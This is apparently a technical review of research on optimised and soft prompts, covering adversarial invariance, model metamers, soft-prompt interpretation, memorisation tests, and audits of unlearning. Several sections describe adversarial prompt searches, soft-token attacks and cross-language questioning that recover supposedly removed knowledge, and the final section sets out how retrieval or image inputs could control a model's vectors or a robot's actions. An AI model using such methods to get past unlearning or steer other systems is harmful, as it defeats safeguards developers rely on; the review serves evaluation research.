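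Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% over seven sets of questions with the irrelevant prompts, 68% with optimised relevant instructions, and 60% with the best standard prompt. On the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, an ordinary instruction to reason step by step did slightly better than the irrelevant prompts. Some of the gain may come from the form of the answers. With standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B's scores on school arithmetic ranged from 47% to 83%, which suggests it was losing marks for reasons other than its arithmetic.

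Batorski and colleagues also found prompts that made models favour the first answer in a list, often more strongly than a direct order to pick it did. But they had asked the generator for prompts on themes of primacy, so the prompts were related to the effect even though they contained no forbidden words. "Toronto" similarly changed the completion about Phoenix through an association the model had learned from ordinary text.

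## What inputs with the same output reveal about representations

Two inputs with the same output may have similar internal states or very different ones. Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. It should label both "The film was great" and "The movie was great" positive, and a good model probably represents them similarly. It may also label a string of gibberish positive. And it may label two reviews positive for different reasons, one because it praises the acting and the other because it ends with five stars.

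A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change does not affect its output, or its state at some layer. Labelling reviews as positive or negative requires invariance to swapping "film" and "movie", but not to replacing a review with gibberish. Two positive reviews may produce the same output even if the network's states differ at every earlier layer.

A transformer almost surely produces different last-token states for different texts, so invariance between texts is a matter of degree inside the model. Invariance is easier to study in images because any array of pixel values is an image that people can look at, while a continuous input to GPT-2 usually corresponds to no text.

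### Images with identical class scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards. It is an invertible function with as many outputs as inputs. The first 1,000 outputs are the logits for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the classifier ignores the rest. To make a test image, the researchers take the logits from one photograph $x_1$ and the ignored numbers from another photograph $x_2$, then run the network backwards:

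$$x_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}\big(z_{\text{logits}}(x_1),\; z_{\text{rest}}(x_2)\big)$$

Suppose an image is two numbers, $F(x,y) = (x+y,\; x-y)$, and the first output is the logit. The image (3, 1) gives (4, 2), and the image (1, 4) gives (5, −3). If we combine the first image's logit, 4, with the second image's second output, −3, and run $F$ backwards, we get the image (0.5, 3.5). This image has the same logit as (3, 1) but is much closer to (1, 4).

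The real network gave the same kind of result. The new pictures looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. The network classifies about as well as the widely used ResNet18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced similar pictures, with approximately equal logits, for an ordinary classifier that can't run backwards.

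Some collisions were inevitable, because 1,000 logits can't distinguish all images. The striking part is that the colliding pictures show different objects. Jacobsen and colleagues call such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example. If $G$ is the network's output, or its state at some layer, and $o$ is a person's judgement of the class, then

$$G(x^*) = G(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x)$$

The better-known kind of adversarial example is the reverse, a small change to an image that alters the network's answer but not the person's.

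Because this network is invertible, it kept all the information about the second photograph. That information was in the outputs that the classifier didn't use, so identical scores don't imply identical internal states. In a similar network trained on handwritten digits, a second classifier that used only the non-logit outputs did better than the one that used the logits.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They tested this on handwritten digits by adding one pixel whose position gave away the answer. A standard ResNet made no errors while the pixel was there and misclassified 74% of the digits once it was gone. The invertible network's error rate rose to 57%. They then added a penalty that applied whenever a second classifier could predict the label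 from the ignored outputs, which reduced the error to 35%. (They report an improvement of up to 38 points, but this seems to be relative to the ResNet. For the same architecture it was 22 points.)

In this experiment the network learned its invariance from the data. It could ignore the digit's shape because the pixel alone was enough to identify the digit.

### Model metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart because they cause the same response at some stage of perception. For example, two different mixtures of light can look like the same yellow. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks that recognise images or speech.

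They ran a natural image through a network and recorded the activations at one stage. They then started from white noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. The search did not favor natural-looking images. They kept a result only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random image pairs match each other, and the network assigned it the same class as the original.

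Each stage of these networks computes its activations from the stage before, so two images that match at one stage also match at all later ones, though they can differ at earlier ones. The first stage whose metamers people fail to recognise therefore shows where the network starts to discard information that people use.

People sorted the images into 16 categories. They easily recognised metamers from the early stages of most networks, but for the last stages of ten standard networks they did little better than chance. The networks themselves classified these images as reliably as the natural ones. The pattern was the same for two speech networks, with listeners picking a word from a list of 793. Metamers from networks trained without category labels were no easier to recognise, so labels aren't the cause.

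Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the others. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. This is good evidence that the task doesn't require the ResNet50's late-stage invariances, because other networks learned the same task without them. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, the metamers that people recognised tended to be the ones other networks recognised.

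Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately perturbed images correctly, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than natural images. This improvement doesn't seem to come from resistance to perturbations, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers. In another comparison, of two networks that were about equally resistant, the one that smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers.

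This kind of training can also make a network ignore too much. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that it makes classifiers more vulnerable to invariance-based examples, in which a small change turns one object into another but the classifier's answer stays the same. A classifier that learns to give one answer throughout a small region around each image will give that answer even where the region includes a different object. The two findings are compatible, because the metamer search starts from noise and can end far from any real image, while Jacobsen's examples stay close to one.

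The metamer test has limits. The activations match only approximately, and a network that copied its input would pass. People may have peculiar invariances of their own, but nobody can run the same search on a human brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such invariances, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks.

Badger's searches on GPT-2 used much the same method as the metamer experiments, but they are weaker evidence about the model's invariances. People in the metamer experiments saw exactly what the network had received, while Badger's readers saw only tokens close to the model's actual input.

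### Different internal routes to the same label

*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting a language model to classify a sentence: an instruction that names the task and the possible labels, demonstrations consisting of example sentences with their labels, and a soft prompt trained on such examples. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 artificial sentences, each with a sentiment, a topic and an intent.

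They measured how well the model's internal states separated the categories, using a quantity called manifold capacity:

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}$$

Here $P$ is the number of categories. To find $D^*$, they projected the states onto random subspaces of different sizes and checked whether a flat boundary could separate one category from the rest. $D^*$ is roughly the number of dimensions at which separation changes from usually failing to usually succeeding. If five categories need 20 dimensions, the capacity is 0.25, and if they need only 10, it is 0.5.

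Demonstrations changed the states of the sentence's own tokens in the early and middle layers, and capacity peaked around layer 12 of 32. Instructions had little effect on those states and mainly changed the last token's state, from about layer 8 onwards. Soft prompts gave higher accuracy than demonstrations, but they produced no peak around layer 12 and mostly affected the later layers.

Soft prompts also made the states less useful for other tasks. For example, a soft prompt trained for sentiment made it much harder to separate the same sentences by topic in the later layers. Demonstrations did this too, but less, and in earlier layers they improved separation even for tasks they didn't illustrate.

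Prompts can also produce similar separation inside the model but different answers. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the researchers chose, but the capacity of the last-token states hardly changed. The states separated the categories whether accuracy was low or high, but when it was low, the output matrix failed to turn that separation into the right words. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that soft prompts succeed mainly by correcting this mismatch.

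Capacity summarises thousands of states in one number. If two prompts give different capacities at the same layer, their states differ, but the model could use different features even when the capacities are equal. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of using vectors outside the vocabulary from the effect of optimisation, because soft prompts differ from ordinary instructions in both ways. Nonsense prompts made of real tokens and optimised for the same tasks might have the same effects in late layers. The experiment does show that prompts can produce similar accuracy through different internal changes, at least in classification tasks with a few possible answers.

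### Getting a model to describe a soft prompt

Projecting a soft prompt to tokens reveals little about it, but a model can also generate a description from the states that the soft prompt produces. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) introduces a method for this called InSPEcT. The method first runs the model on the soft prompt alone and saves the model's states at some layer. It then runs the model on a second prompt, which lists several other tasks with their labels and ends in a row of placeholders, one for each vector of the soft prompt. During this second run, it replaces the placeholders' states at a chosen layer with the saved ones. The model then continues the list, ideally with a description of the soft prompt's task.

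For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions contained all the task's labels. Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt became more accurate during training, and longer soft prompts gave better descriptions. The model still produced relevant labels when Ramati and colleagues replaced the example tasks with nonsense or left them out, so the examples didn't supply the content. The method failed on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need. The soft prompts for TREC had low accuracy, and they left the task out of their results.

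*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that InSPEcT is also very sensitive to which layer the states are taken from and which layer they are inserted into, and that most pairs of layers give nonsense. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 possible pairs, so if we keep the one whose description best matches the known task, some of the match may be luck.

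They trained a translator instead. They generated 5,500 small classification tasks, each with five related labels such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula", and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each task. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take a soft prompt and write out its task's labels. On the tenth of the tasks held back for testing, the translator found 80% of the correct labels. InSPEcT found none, even after they used some of the training tasks to search for its best pair of layers.

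The table compares the two methods on five established tasks. Recall is the share of correct labels that appear in the description, and the F1 score also penalises irrelevant words.

| Task | InSPEcT recall | InSPEcT F1 | Translator recall | Translator F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades (SST-2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
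| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Type of answer (TREC) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

A second translator learned from 539 tasks that were more varied and wrote full instructions, but it was less reliable. For a soft prompt trained to sort film reviews into five grades, it wrote an instruction to sort sentences into invitations, requests to repost a tweet, and information. For a task of judging whether one sentence could be the cause of another, it wrote about plot holes, although it got both answer labels right.

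Kongsomjit and colleagues then used the translations as prompts. For each of 96 new tasks, they generated ten translations and kept the one that worked best on the training examples. They scored the model's answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70. The translations averaged 0.22, about 32% of the soft prompts' score, while InSPEcT's descriptions reached about 13% of it.

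The 32% understates how good the translations are. The original written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so even a perfect description of a task would probably fall far short of the soft prompt. The soft prompt seems to contain much that the description leaves out, perhaps including the exact format of the answers. The translator can't learn to describe this because it learned from descriptions of the tasks, not of how to solve them.

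### Soft prompts inside a sentence

Both methods are attempts to describe a finished soft prompt. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* changes how the soft prompt is trained. The experiments train four vectors so that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gives the same output distribution as it does after an instruction such as "Be concise." Usually the vectors simply come before the user's message. Here they fill the gap in a frame such as "Be ___." or "You should ___.", and the frame changes at each training step.

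Both versions closely matched the effect of the written instruction. The usual version removed 97% of the divergence between the model's original distribution and the target, and the framed version removed 99%. But when the model was asked what the vectors meant, its answers for the usual version included "Rewrite." and a garbled remark about summarising the instruction concisely. For the framed version, it answered "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise."

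With a soft prompt that made the model reply in Spanish, the usual version produced descriptions in Spanish. The framed version produced "Please respond in Spanish."

The post also compares internal states using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a state into a small number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. At layer 17, the written instruction to be concise activated 532 features. The usual soft prompt activated only 5 of these, mostly features that detect noise and anomalies, while the framed one activated 36, including features for brevity and summaries.

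This is an improvement, but 36 out of 532 is still less than 7%. The framed soft prompt and the written instruction have nearly the same output distribution and the same description, yet the soft prompt doesn't activate most of the features that the instruction does. If the autoencoder's features are a fair guide to the model's processing, this is another case where different internal processing leads to nearly the same output.

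A harder test used a change of style with no obvious instruction behind it. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal states made the model write dark literary prose, and the soft prompts learned to imitate this. The framed version removed 66% of the divergence, compared with 76% for the usual version. The framed version's descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." but also an order to speak for "Iaeb Jagthos", who doesn't seem to exist. The study covers three target behaviours in one small model, so it doesn't establish how often the method would work.

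### Meaning or effect

A correct description doesn't by itself show that the vectors have a meaning for the model. Suppose a soft prompt only raises the probability of the words "positive" and "negative". A model with this soft prompt in its context would tend to use those words in a description too. It would get a perfect recall score even if nothing in its states represented the idea of sentiment. The model's descriptions of the Spanish prompt were in Spanish, which is a clear example of a prompt's effect also changing the description.

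Ramati and colleagues have some evidence that is harder to explain this way. They trained soft prompts on SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in this dataset are correlated with particular answers. "Outside", for example, often appears in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. Such words appeared in the descriptions early in training, although they aren't labels. When a description contained one of them, the model also tended to overuse the associated answer for sentences with that word, but on average it showed no such bias when the description didn't contain the word.

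The descriptions therefore contain information about which inputs affect the answer, as well as about the answers themselves. But the evidence is a correlation across soft prompts saved at different points in training, and longer training could produce both the words and the bias. Ramati and colleagues note that they didn't run the causal test of editing the description, converting it back into vectors and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

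The translator's success is even weaker evidence about what soft prompts mean to the original model. Because the translator was trained on thousands of examples, it can use any regularity that links vectors to tasks, including ones the original model doesn't use. Its translations work as prompts to some extent, which confirms that they describe the task, but this doesn't show that the soft prompt works because the model interprets it as that description.

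A better test of meaning would be whether the vectors combine with other words as an adjective or verb does. If the vectors in "Be ___." mean "concise", then "Don't be ___." should make the replies longer, and "Is it rude to be ___?" should get an answer about short replies. The framed Spanish prompt comes closest to passing, because the model could write about speaking Spanish without speaking it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* leaves open whether such prompts combine with one another, and the other two studies don't test combination.

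### Why unrelated inputs get the same output

One explanation is that training doesn't constrain how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. If so, different networks should respond differently to these inputs, as most of them did to each other's metamers. The states that the usual soft prompts produce also fit this explanation. With the soft prompt for the instruction "be concise", the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error at layer 17 was about 50 times what it was with random tokens, so the soft prompt had put the model in a state that text rarely produces.

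Learned invariance explains other cases better. The digit classifiers ignored shape because a single pixel was enough during training. Language models learn from text full of typing errors, missing words and fragments, so it helps them to predict the same continuation for a damaged sentence as for an intact one. The models that answered questions about garbled passages may have been applying this tolerance to much worse damage than usual. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar tolerances, which would also explain why those passages worked on models not used in the search.

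Interference is a third possibility. Many researchers think that networks represent features as directions in the space of internal states, and that they store more features than the space has dimensions. This is called superposition. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

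$$v_j \cdot \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Interference between features can give different inputs the same internal state. Suppose a network represents five features as unit vectors in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. If features 2 and 5, the neighbours of feature 1, are both active with a strength of 1.618, their vectors add up to exactly $v_1$, the vector for feature 1. The network is then in the same state as if feature 1 alone were active with a strength of 1. Ordinary inputs rarely activate features 2 and 5 together at that strength, so the confusion does little harm in training, but an optimiser can search for an input that activates them this way.

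Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small linear networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. The changes that an attack algorithm found had a cosine similarity with those the theory predicts of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted change is the direction in which the score rises fastest. An attack that follows gradients would find it with or without superposition.

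In the transfer experiments, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more similar. The theory can therefore explain why attacks do or don't transfer, but to test it we need to know how each network arranges its features.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested for a causal link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks in networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. Increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when features paired up in opposite directions. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

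Gorton and Lewis could test only the second of these effects in ResNet18, and only indirectly. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the internal states of more resistant networks more accurately, and they take this as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't think of another explanation, but resistant networks might keep less information about each image, which would make their states easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped just as much.

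Language models meet the conditions for interference. Llama-3-8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from a state of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for different tokens can't all be perpendicular. But these experiments used image classifiers and small artificial networks, and none tested nonsense prompts or soft prompts. If interference explained a nonsense prompt's output, the prompt's tokens should activate many unrelated features whose small contributions add up along the direction of that output.

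The evidence from soft prompts, however, fits an unfamiliar state better than a sum of many familiar features. When the usual kind of soft prompt imitated the dark literary style, the autoencoder found only 21 active features, compared with 92 for the framed version, and its reconstruction was about four times worse. This evidence isn't decisive, because an autoencoder that reconstructs a state badly may also miss features that are there.

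## What an output obtained from an optimised input proves

If GPT-2 writes out a paragraph from a recent novel when given an optimised vector, that doesn't prove the paragraph was in the training data or is stored in the weights. The vector itself can carry the text, just as the prompt "Repeat after me: the heron left at noon" contains the sentence to be repeated. The reply to that prompt shows only that the model can copy. An optimised vector can supply text in the same way, but a person can't see it by reading the vector. It is reasonable to infer that the model contains what it produced when a person asks an ordinary question and the reply includes facts that weren't in the question.

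### Comparing the bits

An input can supply the whole output only if it can hold that much information. A GPT-2 vector at 16 bits per number holds 12,288 bits, enough in principle to encode 786 tokens. Models can use only a small part of a vector's capacity, but Kuratov and colleagues found that this was still enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce several pages of a novel from a single vector.

If the input is small, we can calculate how surprising its success is. Let $B$ be the number of bits that the search was free to choose. There are at most $2^B$ such inputs, and under greedy decoding each gives one output. Let $K$ be the text's surprise in bits, meaning $-\log_2$ of the probability that a good predictor gives the text without having seen it. If the text is new to the model too, the chance that any of the inputs produces it is at most

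$$2^{B-K}$$

Ten random GPT-2 tokens contain about 156 bits of information, while a four-token prompt contains about 62. The chance that some four-token prompt produces those ten tokens is therefore at most $2^{-94}$, or about $10^{-28}$. If someone found such a prompt, the other 94 bits would almost certainly have come from the weights.

This test works in only one direction, because an input large enough to specify the output doesn't necessarily contain it. The three vectors for "The sky is" hold 36,864 bits, far more than it takes to specify " blue", but GPT-2 outputs " blue" because of its training, not because someone hid it in the vectors. When the input is this large, we have to look at how the search found it. A search that never used the text, or anything derived from it, could have put the text into the input only by luck. We can also run the same search on a model that never saw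 the text. If the search succeeds just as easily there, its success is no evidence about what either model has stored.

### Memorised text

Jiang and Haghtalab observe that copyright complaints often cite a model's ability to reproduce particular sentences. Their search found inputs that made GPT-2 produce newspaper sentences written years after it was trained, using 12,288 bits of input for each token of output. They therefore advise caution about inferring from outputs alone that a model was trained on private or copyrighted data, especially when the inputs are unlike normal use. There is less reason for caution with ordinary prompts, such as the first line of a poem, because if the model continues with the other thirteen lines, the prompt didn't supply them.

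Continuing a text from its opening is one common test of memorisation, but a developer can defeat it by instructing the model not to quote, which leaves the weights unchanged. Accepting any prompt that produces the text would be too lenient, because the prompt could contain the text. The most direct test would compare models trained with and without the text, but it requires training many models. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose instead to look for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model $M$ produce a text $y$ exactly under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is

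$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where the bars count tokens. They treat a training text as memorised if the ratio is above 1.

The MiniPrompt algorithm starts with five random tokens and runs the GCG search. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer. If it fails, it adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps.

In one example, a search looked for tokens to add to the fixed request "Give me a famous quote." Adding two, "Iron" and "imper", was enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output a 16-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". If the quotation takes about 25 tokens, the ratio of output tokens to added tokens is about 12.

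The example also passes the stricter test of comparing input and output in bits. The two input tokens, from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, hold about 30 bits. The quotation's 25 tokens have a surprise of about 90 to 100 bits, assuming the perplexity of 12 to 17 that GPT-2 XL seems to have on natural text. The fixed request adds a little information by specifying the kind of text, but it doesn't identify this quotation, so most of the quotation must have come from the weights.

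Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the measure on text that Pythia models can't have memorised. They found no prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 random token strings, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. For famous quotations on Pythia-1.4B, the average ratio of target length to prompt length was 1.17, and 47% of the quotations had a ratio above 1. For ChatGPT's paraphrases of the quotations, the average was 0.68, and 11% had a ratio above 1.

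They conclude from the fall that the ratio measures exact memorisation. But most of the paraphrases were presumably not in the training data, so the remaining 11% may be false positives. A model that has memorised a famous sentence can easily produce a paraphrase that keeps half of it.

The threshold of 1 also depends on the weakness of current searches. A prompt token for Pythia holds about 15.6 bits, while a token of ordinary English has about 4 bits of surprise. Because English is this predictable, a perfect search could reach ratios of around 4 on text that the model has never seen. The news sentences stayed below 1 because real searches are far from perfect; Fort needed about eight prompt tokens for each random output token. Better search methods may require a higher threshold. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider setting the threshold at the ratio that an ordinary text-compression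 program achieves on the same passage, which labels far fewer texts as memorised.

They raise a different objection themselves. A short request to count from 1 to 1,000 produces a very long output, so the ratio is very high even though the model is following a rule rather than recalling a document. They leave such cases aside because they are concerned with creative works.

Short facts cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model correctly gives the telephone number of a small-town library. Identifying the library may take at least as many tokens as the number contains, so the ratio is about 1 or less. Yet the prompt contains no part of the number, and could have come from someone who didn't know it. The ratio is low because it includes every prompt token, as if each might carry part of the answer.

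A low ratio doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised the text. MiniPrompt can't show that the prompt it finds is the shortest, so the true ratio may be higher. When GCG was replaced with a random search that uses no gradients, the prompts were slightly longer but the four kinds of text ranked in the same order, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on one search method.

### Hidden skills

A model may have a skill that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes to measure how accessible a skill is by the number of soft-prompt vectors it takes to get it. If $L(n)$ is the model's loss on the task with the best soft prompt of $n$ vectors, and $T$ is an acceptable loss, the "conditional distance" is

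$$C = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le T\,\}$$

If there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point where one more vector reduces the loss by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$S = \min\{\,n : L(n) - L(n+1) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

(The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, so any improvement would satisfy it.) If the loss is 4 with no vectors, 1.2 with one, 1.1 with two and 1.09 with three, then $C$ is 1 for a threshold of 1.5, and $S$ is 2 for an $\epsilon$ of 0.05.

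The table gives Nordby's losses for Pythia-160M on five tasks, with different numbers of vectors.

| Task | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one token | 23.5 | 0.177 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating a nine-token string | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.370 | 0.004 |
| Finding a path across a small grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| Predicting chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
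| Predicting text from its training set | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Language models learn early to continue a repeated pattern, and one to four soft-prompt vectors are enough to start a one-token repetition. Performance on chess kept improving up to 1,024 vectors, where the loss was 0.91, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model has no real ability at chess, and that the soft prompt combined unrelated mechanisms to imitate surface features such as the notation.

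Two features of the experiments help to distinguish bringing out a skill the model already has from supplying a new one. Nordby measured every loss on data that the search hadn't used, so a soft prompt couldn't lower the loss just by storing particular answers. This matters because one Pythia-160M vector has room for the answers to 6,144 four-choice questions. The soft prompts also gave no improvement on the task in the last row of the table, which the model had already trained on extensively. So the method doesn't lower the loss on every task, though this doesn't show what it would do with a skill that the model lacks.

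Testing on unseen data can't rule out that the soft prompt taught the model something general. Nordby trained the chess prompts on games from November 2023 and tested them on games from December. Popular openings recur every month, so a prompt that contained a list of openings would do well on both. These prompts could also store a lot of information. A separate small network generated each of the 512 vectors from the players' ratings. For Pythia-70M, each network had about 66,000 parameters, for a total of about 34 million, nearly half as many as the language model itself.

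A stronger control would repeat the search on a model that can't have the skill, such as one with random weights or one trained on text without chess. Using very few training examples also helps, because if a soft prompt trained on ten questions improves the answers to a thousand unrelated ones, those answers can't have come from the ten.

Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide its abilities from soft prompts, because the search can use the same gradients. This is too strong if it means that a failed search shows that the model lacks an ability. Nordby stopped most searches early for lack of computing power, and on the grid task 16 vectors did better than 64. A soft prompt also can't directly change how a layer divides attention among the tokens of the text. The number of vectors needed is therefore an estimate that depends on the search as well as the model.

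### Removed knowledge

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular information but keeps the rest. The ideal comparison is with a model retrained without that information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes such retraining as infeasible for modern language models and finds that researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. One is to search for an input that makes the model give the removed answers again.

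Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that optimised continuous inputs can make a model produce answers it never learned. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. To each question they added a soft prompt, made of continuous vectors, and optimised it to produce the known answer, using more vectors if the search failed. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed 2.95 vectors on average after training on TOFU, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after each of seven unlearning methods. The original model, which had never seen the invented authors, needed 3.07.

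None of the differences was statistically significant, though the numbers varied so much between questions that the test could have missed a modest one. Even so, the search got the answers from the original model, which can't have contained them, so getting them from an unlearned model doesn't show that unlearning failed.

Chen and colleagues also produced random strings of 150 characters from a single vector and of more than 400 characters from ten. With 94 possible characters, a 150-character string takes about 983 bits, only 1.5% of the bits in one of these models' vectors at 16 bits per number. The vectors might still differ between models, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish vectors found on the original model from those found on the model trained on TOFU. The classifier fitted its training examples but couldn't reliably classify vectors from the unlearned models.

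Prompts made of real tokens hold far less, but Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that they can also hold too much. They examine an earlier experiment in which a 100-token prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a multiple-choice test of about 1,300 questions. The prefix holds about 1,500 bits. Each answer takes 2 bits, so they estimate that the correct answers take

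$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430$$

bits. The real requirement is lower. A prefix that supplied 40% of the answers and left the model to guess the rest would also give 55%, and this takes only 1,040 bits.

The prefix therefore had room for an answer key, but it probably didn't contain one. The earlier researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits. Their search also used the internal states of the model from before unlearning, which could have leaked somewhat more information, but it didn't use most of the answers.

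To show that a prefix can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that copy with seven questions. With this prefix, the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried knowledge from the overfitted copy, or it may just have helped the ordinary model with the multiple-choice format. Optimising a prefix on the ordinary model with the same seven questions would help separate these explanations. Another of their results favours the format explanation, because such a prefix nearly restored an unlearned model's original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but helped little when the model had to generate the answer as text.

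They also found that holding out some questions is not always a sufficient control. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, whose lives it couldn't have known. The questions must share some regularity that gives the answers away. This experiment changed the weights, not the input, but an optimised input could exploit the same regularity.

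Feng and colleagues recommend that tests inject as little information as possible. Translation is one way to do this. Schwarzschild and colleagues used Russian to question a version of Llama-2 that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books, and it correctly explained who Dumbledore and Snape were. The questions contained the names but not the answers. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

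Schwarzschild and colleagues also optimised prompts without any information about the true answers. With these prompts, the model gave 57% of the Harry Potter answers before unlearning and 50% after. This is much better evidence of retained knowledge than an answer obtained with a soft prompt trained to produce it.

Another approach, which needs no search, is to measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer. *SoK* (2025) notes that a model may fail to write a supposedly forgotten answer but still give it a high probability. In the Harry Potter model, the correct answers remained more probable than wrong ones. This test still needs a comparison with a model that was not trained on the books, because correct answers may just be more plausible sentences.

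The goal of unlearning also determines whether a successful search counts as a failure. If the goal is to match a model that never saw the data, any retained information is a failure. If the goal is only to stop users from getting an answer, it matters whether they can supply the input that the search found.

### Who can supply the input, and at what cost

People who have a model's weights can feed it any vectors they like, but they can also retrain it, so special inputs add little to what they can already do.

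Users who type text into a closed model don't have this access. Fort points out two designs that weaken the separation between users and the model's vectors. Some systems retrieve documents from a database and insert them into the model as vectors without turning them back into tokens, so whoever controls the retrieval component controls those vectors. Other systems convert an image into vectors and place them among the token embeddings. Fort also treats image input as direct control, but a user who uploads a picture chooses only its pixels, and the image component may be unable to produce every vector. Someone who can only add a document to the database has the same kind of indirect control.

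An interface that accepts only tokens allows far fewer inputs than one that accepts arbitrary vectors. A full GPT-2 context of 1,024 tokens holds about 16,000 bits, compared with 12.6 million for 1,024 free vectors. Almost all last-token states are then unreachable, but a user can still often get a particular sentence by asking the model to repeat it.

Such a request gives the user nothing new, and Jiang and Haghtalab make the same point about surjectivity. One must already know a text to search for an input that produces it, so the theorem can't be used to extract unknown information. Knowing only part of the output may sometimes be enough, because a model that has begun a passage tends to continue it, and the continuation then comes from the model. Jiang and Haghtalab leave open how much of the output one must know beforehand.

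Jiang and Haghtalab reach a different conclusion about machines that act, where the output matters even if someone already knew what it would be. They prove that in one common robot design, where a transformer receives a new observation before each action, almost any sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observations. The proof assumes that an observation can be any vector, but a real robot's cameras and other sensors may not be able to produce the required ones. Jiang and Haghtalab also take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training isn't a sufficient defence on its own.

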